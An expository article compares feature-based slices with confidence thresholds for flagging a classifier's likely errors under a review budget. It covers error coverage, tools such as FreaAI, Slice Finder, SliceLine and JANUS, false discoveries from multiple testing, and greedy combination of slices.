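# Feature-based slices and confidence thresholds as ways to find a classifier's likely errors

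## A classifier's errors and two ways to flag them in advance

A classifier is a model that gives each case one label from a fixed list, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" for a loan, or "genuine" or "fraudulent" for a card payment. The cases are often rows in a table, with a column for each feature, such as age, income or weekly working hours. The model learns from past cases with known outcomes and then predicts the labels of new ones. Some of those predictions will be wrong, and the people who rely on them would like to know which ones before the outcomes are known.

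We can identify groups of cases in which a classifier's errors are unusually common, even though nobody can settle in advance whether each individual prediction is wrong. One approach describes the group by its features, for example "applicants over 60 who work more than 40 hours a week". The usual approach collects every case in which the model assigns a low probability to its own prediction. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022), a manuscript that went online in May 2023, compares the two approaches and is the source of most of the basic definitions.

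### Late labels and scarce reviewers

In consumer lending, the true label can take 12 to 36 months to arrive because the loan has to mature first. In fraud detection, the wait is 30 to 180 days because a dispute or investigation has to finish. Both figures come from *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Labels are also delayed in medicine when they depend on whether something later happens to a patient. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from late labels, adds that observation may stop after a fixed period, before some labels are known.

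Other labels never become available, such as whether an applicant a lender turned away would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a missing-data problem that distorts both the training and the testing of a credit model.

Reviewers' time is also limited, and the model would save no work if a person rechecked every prediction. Ackerman and colleagues therefore set a budget, which is a cap on the share of cases that a rule may flag, and give 10% as an example of a manageable size.

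### Build data and evaluation data

Finding where a classifier goes wrong requires labelled cases that were not used to train it, called the build data. A model tends to make fewer mistakes on its training cases than on new ones, so its errors on the training cases are a poor guide. For each case, y is the true label and ŷ is the label the model predicts. The indicator Z is 1 if ŷ = y and 0 if the prediction is wrong. Searching for error-prone features requires only the features and Z, not the model's inner workings.

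Researchers test the rule on evaluation data, which are cases they did not use to create it. They withhold the true labels while applying the rule, then use them to count the errors it caught. In everyday use, new cases have no labels yet, so a rule is needed to flag likely errors.

Ackerman and colleagues assume that both sets are random samples from one population. That assumption is harder to meet when labels arrive late, because a lender who builds a rule today has to use loans that have already ended. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark for predicting credit default, warns that if a dataset keeps only closed loans, its most recent loans include too many early defaults and early repayments, since the others are still running. Kozodoi and colleagues also point out that accepted applicants are the ones who looked least risky, so testing a credit model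 on them alone makes it look better than it is. A rule built on the same loans reflects few of the errors that the model would make on other applicants.

Neither approach can detect a change in the relation between features and outcomes if the features themselves stay the same. Solozobov made such a change to data on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. Four monitors that tracked the features and the model's scores showed a difference of exactly zero, necessarily, because none of them takes outcomes as input. Likewise, a flagging rule that depends on features or on the model's probabilities will keep picking the same cases after the errors have moved elsewhere.

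### Two rules for one applicant

Suppose an applicant is 45 years old and works 50 hours a week. The classifier predicts that she will repay, with a confidence of 0.93. Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts. The probability of the true label would be a better guide to errors, but nobody knows the true label yet. With only two labels, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because the classifier picks the more likely one.

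A feature-based rule might flag every applicant aged 33 to 64 who works 41 or more hours a week. All the cases that meet a short condition like this form a slice. The applicant is in this slice, so the rule flags her whatever the model's confidence. A confidence-based rule might flag every prediction with a confidence below 0.70. This rule does not flag her, because the model's confidence in her case is 0.93. If it were 0.58, both rules would flag her, but only the confidence-based rule would flag a 25-year-old with the same confidence. A flagged prediction may still be correct, since each rule only identifies a group that had a higher error rate than average on the build data.

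Both are flagging rules, fixed criteria that anyone can apply to any set of cases to get a flagged set. Ackerman and colleagues call the rule an attention rule and the flagged set an attention set. They use "strategy" only for the procedure that produces a rule from build data, such as searching many possible slices for those with the most errors. The flagged set can be used to diagnose the model's weaknesses, send doubtful cases to a person, or replace the model's prediction with a default decision.

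A slice rule needs only the features of a new case, so it can be used with a model that outputs only labels. A confidence threshold needs the model's probabilities for every new case, but it is much easier to set. One sorts the build cases by confidence and raises the cut-off as long as the flagged share stays within the budget. Ackerman and colleagues write that every strategy needs true labels at this stage, but their method for setting a threshold doesn't use them. True labels are needed only to measure how well the threshold did, whereas a search for slices needs them from the start.

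The threshold is the usual choice for good reason. Suppose that p is the true probability that an applicant with given features will default, and that the model outputs exactly this p. It predicts the more likely label, so its chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. That chance is greatest at p = 0.5, where confidence is lowest. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, conclude that reviewers with a fixed budget who want the most correct decisions should take the cases closest to 0.5. A slice adds nothing in this setting, but the setting is idealized, because Muric and Minton assume exact probabilities "for the sake of simplicity" and a reviewer who is never wrong. For image classifiers, too, the highest predicted probability "remains the canonical baseline" for spotting errors, according to *A Canary in the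 Neural Mine* (2026), which studies the errors that models make with high confidence.

Both rules are built to stay within a review budget on the build data, but on new cases the same rule may flag more than the budget allows, or nothing at all. A team that plans for the average load will sometimes have more cases than it can read. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) measures how often this happens in simulated fraud review, using a different method for deciding what people must check. On one dataset, the method sent 46.0% of cases to review on average, but a team able to handle 50% would have had too many in 40.8% of the simulated periods. On another, the average was 24.1%, and the load exceeded a 30% limit in 8.8% of periods.

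### Error rate and error coverage

Two numbers describe how good a flagged set is. Its error rate is the share of flagged cases that the classifier got wrong. Its error coverage is the share of all the classifier's errors that are in the flagged set. If flagging is treated as a search for errors, the error rate is the search's precision and the error coverage is its recall.

Ackerman and colleagues illustrate both methods with a made-up set of 1,000 build cases on which the classifier makes 50 errors, an overall error rate of 0.05.

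| | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 37 | 99 |
| Errors among them | 13 | 21 |
| Error coverage | 13/50 = 0.26 | 21/50 = 0.42 |
| Error rate | 13/37 ≈ 0.351 | 21/99 ≈ 0.212 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.299 | 0.282 |

A 5% budget would allow 50 flagged cases, but the rule flags only 37. It has to flag whole slices, and the next slice may contain more than the 13 cases left in the budget.

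A random draw of 37 cases would include about two errors, since a random 3.7% of the cases should contain about 3.7% of the errors. The rule finds 13, seven times as many. At the larger budget, it finds a little over four times as many errors as chance would. The larger set contains more errors in total, but they make up a smaller share of its cases.

To compare the two sets with a single figure, Ackerman and colleagues take the harmonic mean of error coverage a and error rate b, which is 2ab/(a + b). For the smaller set that is 2 × 0.26 × 0.351 / (0.26 + 0.351), or 0.299. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A useless rule that flags all 1,000 cases has an error coverage of 1 and an error rate of 0.05, so its harmonic mean is only 0.095. Its ordinary average would be 0.525, well above the figure for either set in the table.

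If m is the number of errors in the flagged set, n the number of flagged cases and M the total number of errors, then a = m/M and b = m/n, and their harmonic mean is 2m/(M + n). This is 26/87 for the smaller set and 42/149 for the larger one. The denominator M + n equals 2m plus the number of errors the rule missed plus the number of correct predictions it flagged, so a missed error and a needless check lower the measure equally.

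Few users would accept that trade-off. The larger set has 62 more cases to read than the smaller one and contains 8 more errors, or nearly eight extra cases per extra error. If a missed error costs a lender more than eight reviews do, the larger set is better, even though its harmonic mean is lower. That seems likely, because a missed error can mean a bad loan, while a review takes a clerk a few minutes. Ackerman and colleagues are careful to say only that the smaller set "may be" the preferred one.

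Most of the errors fall outside the flagged set, whichever size is used. The smaller set leaves 37 errors among 963 unflagged cases, an error rate of 0.038, and the larger set leaves 29 among 901, a rate of 0.032. If reviewers correct every error in the flagged cases, the error rate over all 1,000 cases falls from 0.05 to 0.037 with the smaller set and 0.029 with the larger. Neither review budget makes the classifier safe to use without further checks.

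### The other meaning of "coverage"

Coverage has a different meaning in the neighbouring field of abstaining classifiers, also called selective classifiers, which may decline to answer when a case looks too hard. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the probability that a case falls in the region where the model answers. The error rate on the answered cases is the selective risk, and a risk-coverage curve plots this risk against coverage. Recent papers still use the term this way. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), coverage is the percentage of cases for which the model must give a prediction, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at coverage levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

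If flagging a case counts as abstaining on it, both abstention coverage and error coverage can be computed for the made-up example. With 37 cases flagged, the classifier answers the other 963, so its abstention coverage is 0.963 and its selective risk is the 0.038 found above. The error coverage of the same flagged set is 0.26. As the budget grows, abstention coverage falls and error coverage rises, reaching 0.901 and 0.42 with 99 cases flagged. A "coverage of 90%" is therefore ordinary in the abstention literature, but in the literature that uses error coverage it would mean that a rule had caught 90% of the errors, far more than either flagged set in the example.

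## What a slice is and how slices with many errors are found

A slice can combine several conditions, each on a different feature, and its cases must meet all of them. A condition on a numerical feature gives a range, such as ages 33 to 64. A condition on a categorical feature, such as occupation, gives one or more allowed values. Most tools stop at two or three conditions, because a longer list is harder to read and fewer cases satisfy it.

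*Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a made-up table of 16 loan applicants, on which a classifier makes three errors. All three errors are among the nine men, so the slice "male" has an error rate of 0.33, against 0.19 overall. Men aged 30 to 50 form a slice of four cases with two errors, and so do men of European ethnicity. Two applicants are in both of these smaller slices, and the classifier is wrong about one of them.

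Clustering, unlike slicing, groups cases that are similar across all their features. The members of a cluster may still vary widely in age, income and occupation, so the group can't be defined in a short phrase. Similar cases also don't necessarily share errors. Chung, Kraska and colleagues clustered census and card-payment data in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), and the model did about as well on the average cluster as on the remaining cases.

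A decision tree comes closer because each of its final groups, or leaves, is a slice. The tree splits the cases in two by comparing one feature with a cut-off, then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. But two leaves of the same tree never share a case. If a tree divides the men in the toy table by age and has a leaf for men aged 30 to 50, it cannot also have one for all men of European ethnicity.

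Subgroup discovery, an older branch of data mining, looks for rules of the same form as a slice, but the target can be anything, such as whether a customer buys a certain product. Slice finding is the special case in which the target is the classifier's error.

### How FreaAI searches

*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes an IBM tool that finds slices using the features, the true labels and the model's predictions.

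1. Compute Z, the indicator of a correct prediction, for every build case.
2. List every set of one, two or three features. A table with 14 features has 14 single features, 91 pairs and 364 triples, or 469 sets.
3. For each set, fit a decision tree that predicts Z from those features alone.
4. Walk through the tree and keep the groups that have enough cases and a low enough accuracy. By default, the accuracy has to be 4% below the lower end of the confidence interval for the classifier's overall accuracy.
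5. Drop any group whose low accuracy could easily be due to chance.

FreaAI ignores how well each tree predicts Z. If the classifier is right 85% of the time, a tree can hardly do better than predicting "right" for every case, but one of its groups may still have twice the usual error rate. Fitting hundreds of small trees also allows groups to overlap, since groups from different trees can share cases.

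The paper gives the minimum slice size in step 4 as 0.5% of the number of errors, but the smallest slices in its results are consistent with 5%. For example, the smallest slice has 108 cases on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records labeled by income.

FreaAI's second method for numerical features needs no tree. It starts with the highest-density interval, the shortest range of values that contains a given share of the cases, say 90%. It then shrinks the interval to the shortest one containing 85% and compares the classifier's accuracy on the two. If accuracy falls, the smaller interval is a candidate slice. If accuracy rises, at least one of the two strips cut off must contain more than its share of errors, so FreaAI checks both. In later rounds, it drops the densest range and repeats the process on the remaining cases until there are too few.

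For example, in a dataset of frog calls with 2,159 test cases, the interval of one acoustic feature that contains 90% of the cases runs from −0.077 to 0.273 and has an accuracy of 0.9840. Narrowing it to 85% of the cases, from −0.046 to 0.269, raises the accuracy to 0.9858, so the 108 or so cases in the two discarded strips must have an accuracy of only about 0.95. To find slices on two features, FreaAI can take a slice from the first round and run the same procedure on another feature inside it.

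Ackerman and colleagues also tried clustering in the FreaAI study. They found groups with low accuracy this way, but could not describe them in terms that a user could act on.

### What it found in census data

The classifier for the Adult data was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 85.2% of 14,653 test cases correctly and made about 2,170 errors. The table lists four of the slices FreaAI reported. The last column, error coverage, can be calculated from the other figures.

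| Slice | Cases | Accuracy | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 33 to 64 | 8,538 | 0.797 | 0.80 |
| Age 33 to 64 and 41 or more hours a week | 3,019 | 0.749 | 0.35 |
| One category of family relationship | 692 | 0.699 | 0.10 |
| 40 to 43 hours a week and one category of employer | 141 | 0.673 | 0.02 |

The first slice contains four-fifths of the errors but also 58% of the cases. The error rate is 0.20 inside it and about 0.07 outside, so the model's error rate clearly varies with age. The slice is far too large to flag for a team that can review only 10% of cases (1,465). Adding the condition on hours reduces it to 21% of cases, which is still over the limit. The two small slices are well within the limit but together contain at most 12% of the errors. A useful flagging rule therefore has to combine several slices.

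On Adult, FreaAI reported 306 of the 321 candidate slices that the trees produced and 107 of the 108 from the interval method. Across the study's seven prediction tasks, the trees produced between 25 and 2,332 candidates, of which between 23 and 1,640 passed the final test. The 1,640 slices came from predicting the genus of the frogs, where the classifier made only about 70 errors, so most of the slices must be slightly different descriptions of the same errors.

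### Testing a slice against a random draw

FreaAI's final test compares the slice with a random group of the same size. Let N be the number of build cases and K the number that the classifier got right. A slice has n cases, k of them right. If someone drew n cases at random without replacement, the number of correct predictions among them, X, would follow the hypergeometric distribution. The p-value is the chance of drawing a group at least as bad as the slice:

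P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(K, x) · C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), summed over x = 0, 1, …, k.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. FreaAI keeps a slice if its p-value is below 0.05.

Ackerman and colleagues give an example from the Statlog data on German credit applicants. The classifier got 230 of 300 cases right, or 76.7%. In the slice of applicants with one type of credit history, it got 14 of 21 right, or 66.7%. A random draw of 21 cases would contain 16.1 correct predictions on average, and the chance of 14 or fewer is about 0.193. FreaAI drops the slice because a result this low is too likely to occur by chance. It would have kept the slice if 12 or fewer predictions had been correct.

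Doubling the slice to 42 cases with 28 right leaves its accuracy unchanged. The FreaAI paper mistakenly gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this doubled slice and counts it as significant, but the paper's own formula gives about 0.076. The doubled slice would be significant with 27 right (p ≈ 0.036), as would a slice three times the size of the original with 42 right out of 63 (p ≈ 0.028).

The accuracy of a random group varies less as the group grows. For random draws of 21 cases from these 300, the standard deviation of accuracy is about 0.089, so a shortfall of 0.10 is only 1.1 standard deviations. The same shortfall is 1.65 standard deviations for 42 cases and 2.1 for 63.

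The p-value is therefore a poor way to rank slices for review. It reflects how sure we can be that a slice is worse than average, so a large slice can have a very small p-value even if it is only a little worse. On Adult, the slice for ages 33 to 64 has a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹³, and a reviewer would find an error in about one case in five. A slice of 122 people with capital gains between 3,942 and 4,934 has a much larger p-value, 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, but its accuracy is only 0.688, so a reviewer would find an error in about one case in three.

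### Slice Finder, SliceLine and AutoSlicer

Slice Finder, the earlier tool by Chung and colleagues, separates the size of the difference from the evidence for it. It compares the model's average loss inside the slice with its average loss on all other cases. The usual loss is log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The effect size is

φ = √2 · (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside),

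so a value of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. On census data, the model's log loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28. For people with doctorates the loss was 0.56 and the effect size 0.33. A slice has to reach a minimum effect size, which the user sets, and also pass a t-test on the difference in loss.

The search first divides numerical features into bins. It tests all slices defined by one condition, reports those that pass, and adds a second condition only to those that fail. This method, called lattice search, goes through all combinations this way, so it can report overlapping slices. Slice Finder can use a single decision tree instead, but the tree did worse. On a set of 984 card payments, the tree found only seven slices before its leaves became too small to split. Chung and colleagues also flipped half the labels in some slices,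 and the lattice search recovered those slices more accurately than the tree did.

Because Slice Finder reports the broadest slice first, it can miss narrower slices with higher error rates. Once "ages 33 to 64" has passed, with an error rate of 0.20, Slice Finder never tests "ages 33 to 64 and 41 or more hours a week", where the error rate is 0.25. In the census experiment, the top result was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 cases. A slice that large gives a developer a helpful hint but doesn't help a reviewer who can check only a few cases.

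Log loss is also a problem for finding errors because it is higher for correct predictions made with less confidence. A correct prediction has a loss of 0.60 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95. A slice can therefore rank high because the model is often unsure there, even if it is seldom wrong, and a confidence threshold would pick up those cases anyway. Using Z instead of log loss avoids this problem.

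SliceLine, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, drops the rule about broad slices and gives every slice a single score:

score = α · (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / slice size − 1).

In this formula, n is the number of cases in the whole dataset, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The first term raises the score of slices with high error rates, and the second lowers the score of small slices. SliceLine returns the K slices with the highest positive scores, where the user chooses K. It leaves out slices with fewer than 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is higher.

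The weight matters a great deal, as the formula shows when applied to the four slices from the Adult table.

| Slice | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 33 to 64 | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Age 33 to 64 and 41 or more hours | −1.58 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| One relationship category | −9.57 | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| 40 to 43 hours and one employer category | −50.9 | −4.00 | 0.17 |

At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balancing the two terms, no slice can have a positive score, because the score reduces to n / (2 · slice size) · (error coverage − 1) and error coverage cannot exceed 1. Most of their experiments use 0.95, where a slice needs more than about 5% of all the classifier's errors to score above zero, however high its error rate is. SliceLine can therefore miss the small slices with high error rates that would fit into a tight budget. At 0.99, this minimum falls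 to about 1% of the errors, and the order of the slices changes. The last slice in the table would still drop out, because its 141 cases are just under 1% of the data.

SliceLine finds the true top K slices, at least among those built from the chosen bins and up to the chosen number of conditions. Adding a condition to a slice can never increase its size or its number of errors, so SliceLine can calculate the best score any narrower version could reach. If that score is below the K best found so far, it skips all the narrower versions without checking them against the data. On one day of advertising data from the company Criteo, with 192 million rows, only 209 of 75.6 million feature values were common enough to consider, and searching slices of up to six conditions took under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers.

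*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) accepts measures that are not simple averages over cases, such as the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It estimates the uncertainty of each difference by resampling the data 20 times and keeps slices with a p-value below 0.01. When there are too many possible slices to test, it first adds conditions to the slices that came closest to significance. On a census sample of 3,918 cases, it found most of the significant slices within its first 12,000 candidates, while a search without this prioritization took about 25,000. This shortcut can miss pairs of features that cause errors only in combination, because neither feature looks suspicious alone and their combination is therefore tested late, if at all.

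These comparisons date from 2018 to 2022, but the tools are still used as points of reference. The 2025 survey by Godfrey and colleagues also lists a newer tool, InfoMoD, which picks the slices that best summarise where accuracy is above or below average.

### False slices from thousands of tests

A p-value of 0.05 means that one random group in 20 would look as bad as the slice being tested. Testing one slice carries a modest risk of a false alarm, but a program that tests thousands will almost certainly report some slices that look bad only by chance. Chung and colleagues point out that with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 0.34.

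AutoSlicer tested as many as 63,861 candidate slices on its 3,918 census cases. If the classifier were equally accurate everywhere, about 1% of those tests, or some 640, would still come out significant, and about half of these would be for slices that look worse than average. The program reported 303 slices. The comparison is rough because that count leaves out slices contained in other significant ones. Many of the 303 may well be real, but Liu and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests, so we can't tell which ones.

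FreaAI doesn't correct for multiple tests either. Ackerman and colleagues leave the correction to later work and call their p-value an "initial sanity check". The check is also weaker than it looks because it compares each slice with a random draw, although a tree chose the slice's boundaries because errors were concentrated there. On the 300 Statlog cases, the trees proposed 639 slices and 185 passed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/639, or about 0.00008. The p-value of the doubled credit-history slice would be far above that threshold.

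The problem mostly disappears on a large dataset. All of these Adult slices would remain significant if the significance threshold were divided by 321, the number of candidates the trees produced there, and most would do so by a huge margin. The problem is therefore mainly a reason to distrust slices from small samples.

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely when the minimum slice size is large, the list of results is short and a person reviews it. Their program computes no p-values. Neither does the sliceline library for Python, whose documentation lists a score, an error total and a size for each slice.

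Slice Finder is the only one of the four with a built-in control on false discoveries, called alpha-investing. The search starts with an allowance for false discoveries. A test that finds nothing uses up some of it, and a test that finds a bad slice adds to it. This is meant to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a set fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. Unlike Bonferroni, alpha-investing doesn't need the number of tests in advance, which suits a user who keeps asking for more slices. The results depend on the order of the tests, so Slice Finder begins with the largest slices, whose high error is most likely to be real.

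Slice Finder's testing procedure is flawed because it first discards every slice with a small effect size and then runs the t-test only on the rest, using the same losses both times. If losses vary about as much inside a slice as outside it, the t statistic of a small slice is roughly its effect size times the square root of its number of cases. With the minimum effect size of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues use in several experiments, any slice of 20 or more cases that passes the first filter has a t of at least 1.79, which is enough to pass an ordinary test at the 0.05 level. The allowance for multiple tests covers only the slices that passed the filter, not the thousands it removed.

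It is safer to look for slices on one part of the data and check them on another. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) built a procedure called JANUS around this idea and measured how often it goes wrong. They applied it to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the statistics are the same for a classifier. An auditor first writes a fixed list of yes/no properties of the questions, such as "the question is long", and each property defines a slice. JANUS then computes the difference in error rate between questions with the property and those without it.

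JANUS uses decoys to estimate how many properties would show a large difference by chance. To make a decoy, it shuffles a property's yes and no labels at random among the questions, which keeps the group sizes the same but removes any link to the errors. Suppose there are 41 real properties and 100 decoys, and 5 of the decoys show a difference above some cut-off. About 5% of the real properties, or two, should then exceed it by chance. If four real properties exceed it, around half of them are probably false positives. JANUS uses the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimated fraction of false positives at or below 10%. The properties that pass are then tested on the second half of the data, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

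Repantis and colleagues ran three audits. In the first, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and some of the 160 questions deliberately required more lookups than others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, five of them related to the longer chains of lookups. The error rate was 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the rest. The other two audits used samples from public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115), and JANUS confirmed no properties on either. SliceLine still returned slices that would have seemed worth pursuing to anyone who had only its output. Their error rates were 55 to 57% on MuSiQue and 85 to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with overall rates of 44% and 51%.

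In a related test on LongBench v2, questions dense in names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others in the first half of the data (p = 0.008). But this property was one of 34 candidates, and correcting for that number raised the p-value to 0.28. In the second half of the data, the difference shrank to 5 points. A flagging rule's error coverage may also drop on new cases.

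The decoys were no better than standard statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks all p-values and accepts the smallest ones up to a limit that depends on the number of tests. It picked the same six properties in the first audit and none in the other two. To count false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. On LongBench v2, JANUS still selected something in 23.0% of the runs and confirmed it in 8.5%, compared with 4.6% and 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. This is largely because there were too few decoys, since the largest of 41 real differences will quite often exceed all 100 decoys by chance. With 1,000 decoys, the rates fell to 9.8% and 3.7%.

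This caution also causes JANUS to miss real slices. Repantis and colleagues simulated data with one real bad slice, using the sample sizes of their audits. When the error rate inside the slice was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than outside, JANUS confirmed the slice in fewer than 10% of the runs. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points, or 46 in the LongBench v2 setting. The difference in the German credit example was about 10 points. With a few hundred labelled cases, a team therefore has to choose between accepting many false slices and missing most of the real ones whose error rates are moderately higher.

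### Slices of text and images

Images and free text have no columns for age or income, so someone has to create the features first. One option is to label what each item contains. Godfrey and colleagues describe a model that sorts photographs into kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms. If annotators mark the objects in each photograph, "contains a chair" becomes a yes/no feature that any of the tools above can use. In 2025 they still listed slicing for large language models as an open problem, partly because it is unclear which features to use for a task such as writing. The yes/no properties in the JANUS audits are one solution for questions whose answers can be checked.

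The other option is to let a program group the images and describe the groups afterwards. Domino (2022) clusters images by their representation in a model trained on both pictures and captions, then retrieves a phrase that fits each cluster. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the phrase comes from a second model and may have little to do with why the classifier failed.

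CB-SLICE works only with concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether an image shows certain named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the label from those estimates alone. The method takes the images that the model got wrong and finds the concepts whose scores, if corrected, would change the prediction most. It then clusters the images by the model's scores on those concepts and names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

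The description is therefore tied to the model's own reasoning, but the resulting groups are labeled clusters, not slices in the sense used for tables. They consist entirely of errors because CB-SLICE leaves out the images that the model got right. Using such a group to flag new images would first require counting how many correct predictions have the same concept scores.

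## Joining slices into one rule that fits a review budget

A slice search produces a list that reviewers can't use as a rule. Ackerman and colleagues write that a search may find several thousand slices, which together often cover a large share of the data. Flagging every case in any of them would probably exceed the review budget.

Taking only the best few slices wastes much of the budget, because the best slices often describe the same cases. In *Diverse subgroup set discovery*, van Leeuwen and Knobbe (2012) found that the 100 top-ranked subgroups on the Emotions dataset covered almost exactly the same cases. Two well-chosen subgroups could have told the cases apart as well as all 100 did. This usually happens because several features carry similar information. In their road accident example, the top four subgroups are "at least one death", "at least two deaths", "fatal accident" and "not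 damage only", while "at night" ranks fifth.

A usable rule joins the selected slices with "or", so it flags any case that falls in at least one of them. A case that falls in three slices still needs only one review.

### Three ways to order the slices

Ackerman and colleagues order the slices and add them one by one until the next would exceed the budget. They compare three strategies that differ only in how they order the slices.

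**Set cover** re-ranks the remaining slices after every addition. For each one, it counts the errors and correct predictions that are not already flagged. It then adds the slice with the highest ratio of those errors to those correct predictions. The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step and never goes back. Ackerman and colleagues prefer it based on their experiments.

**Rank order** uses a score between 0 and 1 that FreaAI gives each slice. The score weighs the slice's size against its error rate, because larger slices tend to have lower error rates. It does not account for overlap between slices.

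**Random order** shuffles the list of slices as a control. Every slice has already passed a significance test (p < 0.01 in this study), so even a random selection of slices should contain more errors than a random draw of cases. If set cover does no better than random order, its ordering adds no benefit beyond that of the slices themselves.

Each order of slices is computed once, for a budget of 20%. The rule for a smaller budget uses as many slices from the top of that order as will fit, so the rule for a larger budget never catches fewer errors on the build data. The drawback is that there is no rule for a budget smaller than the first slice. For example, if the first slice contains 8% of the cases, a 5% budget has no rule, even if the second slice would fit by itself.

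### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 build cases and that reviewers can check 100 cases. A search has found three slices.

| Slice | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Errors per correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| B | 50 | 18 | 0.36 | 18/32 = 0.56 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 9/21 = 0.43 |

A and B share 30 cases, 15 of them errors. C shares no cases with either.

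Set cover starts with B. Slice A would now add 30 cases but only 5 errors, so its ratio of errors to correctly classified cases falls to 5/25, or 0.20. C's ratio is still 0.43, so set cover adds C next. The flagged set then has 80 cases and 27 errors, an error coverage of 54%. Adding A would bring it to 110 cases, which is over the review budget, so the process stops.

Ordering the slices by error rate, a simple stand-in for rank order, selects B and then A, which leaves no room in the review budget for C. B and A also total 80 cases, but they contain only 23 errors, or 46% of all errors.

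Any two of the slices fit within the budget but all three don't, so a random order is equally likely to select each pair. It would catch 26.3 errors on average, more than ordering by error rate. The example is small and invented, but it shows that a sensible-looking order can catch fewer errors than a random one does on average.

Set cover also misses the best pair, A and C, which together have 90 cases and 29 errors, a coverage of 58%. It picks B first because B has a better ratio, which leaves 20 places in the budget that no remaining slice can use.

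### What greedy selection can guarantee

It is easy to try every combination of three slices, but the 306 slices that FreaAI reported on the Adult data have 2³⁰⁶ combinations. That is too many to try, so it matters how far a greedy method can fall short of the best combination.

The closest standard problem is budgeted maximum coverage, which Khuller, Moss and Naor (1999) studied in *The budgeted maximum coverage problem*. Each set uses a fixed amount of the budget, and the aim is to cover items of the greatest total value within it. Greedy selection, which picks sets by value per unit of budget, can fail badly because a set that uses little of the budget may still leave too little for a much better one. Khuller and colleagues combined greedy selection with a search over starting combinations to guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. No fast algorithm can guarantee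 more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Covering a Few Submodular Constraints and Applications* (2025) restates a result that greedy selection alone also reaches 63% if its last set may exceed the budget.

These guarantees don't apply to slices, because the number of reviews a slice adds depends on which slices are already in the rule. Slice A adds 60 reviews by itself but only 30 after B. The problem is much harder when each covered item counts against the budget, as *The Ground-Set-Cost Budgeted Maximum Coverage Problem* (van Heuven van Staereling, de Keijzer and Schäfer, 2025) explains. If each set uses a fixed amount of the budget, its benefit per unit of budget can only fall as other sets cover its items, but if the budget is counted per item, that ratio can also rise. For example, a slice with 10 errors and 30 correct predictions starts with a ratio of errors to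 correct predictions of 0.33, but if other slices have already flagged 25 of the correct predictions and none of the errors, the ratio for what remains is 2.

Greedy selection doesn't account for such a rise. Suppose four slices share the same 60 correct predictions, and each has nine errors of its own. Together they have 96 cases and 36 errors, which fits a budget of 100 cases. A fifth slice has 10 errors and 22 correct predictions. It has the best ratio, so set cover takes it first. Adding any of the other four would then add 69 cases and bring the total to 101, which is over budget. Set cover therefore stops with 10 errors, although the other four slices would have given 36.

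This example adapts one from Curtis, Pemmaraju and Polgreen's 2010 paper, *Budgeted Maximum Coverage with Overlapping Costs*. They wanted to choose members of a mailing list for infectious-disease specialists whose posts would point to important discussions and few unimportant ones. Their greedy method uses the same ratio as the one for set cover, but only the unimportant discussions count against the budget. They proved that the method can perform arbitrarily badly, and that a good approximation for their problem would also give one for another problem, for which researchers have long failed to find any.

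Van Heuven van Staereling and colleagues (2025) go further, showing that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result if the exponential time hypothesis, a common conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve, is true. They leave open the case in which every item uses the same amount of the budget, as every flagged case does in a review budget. That case is still difficult, because if the data contained a thousand identical copies of each correct prediction, the errors would use a negligible part of the budget and the problem would become the one that Curtis and colleagues studied.

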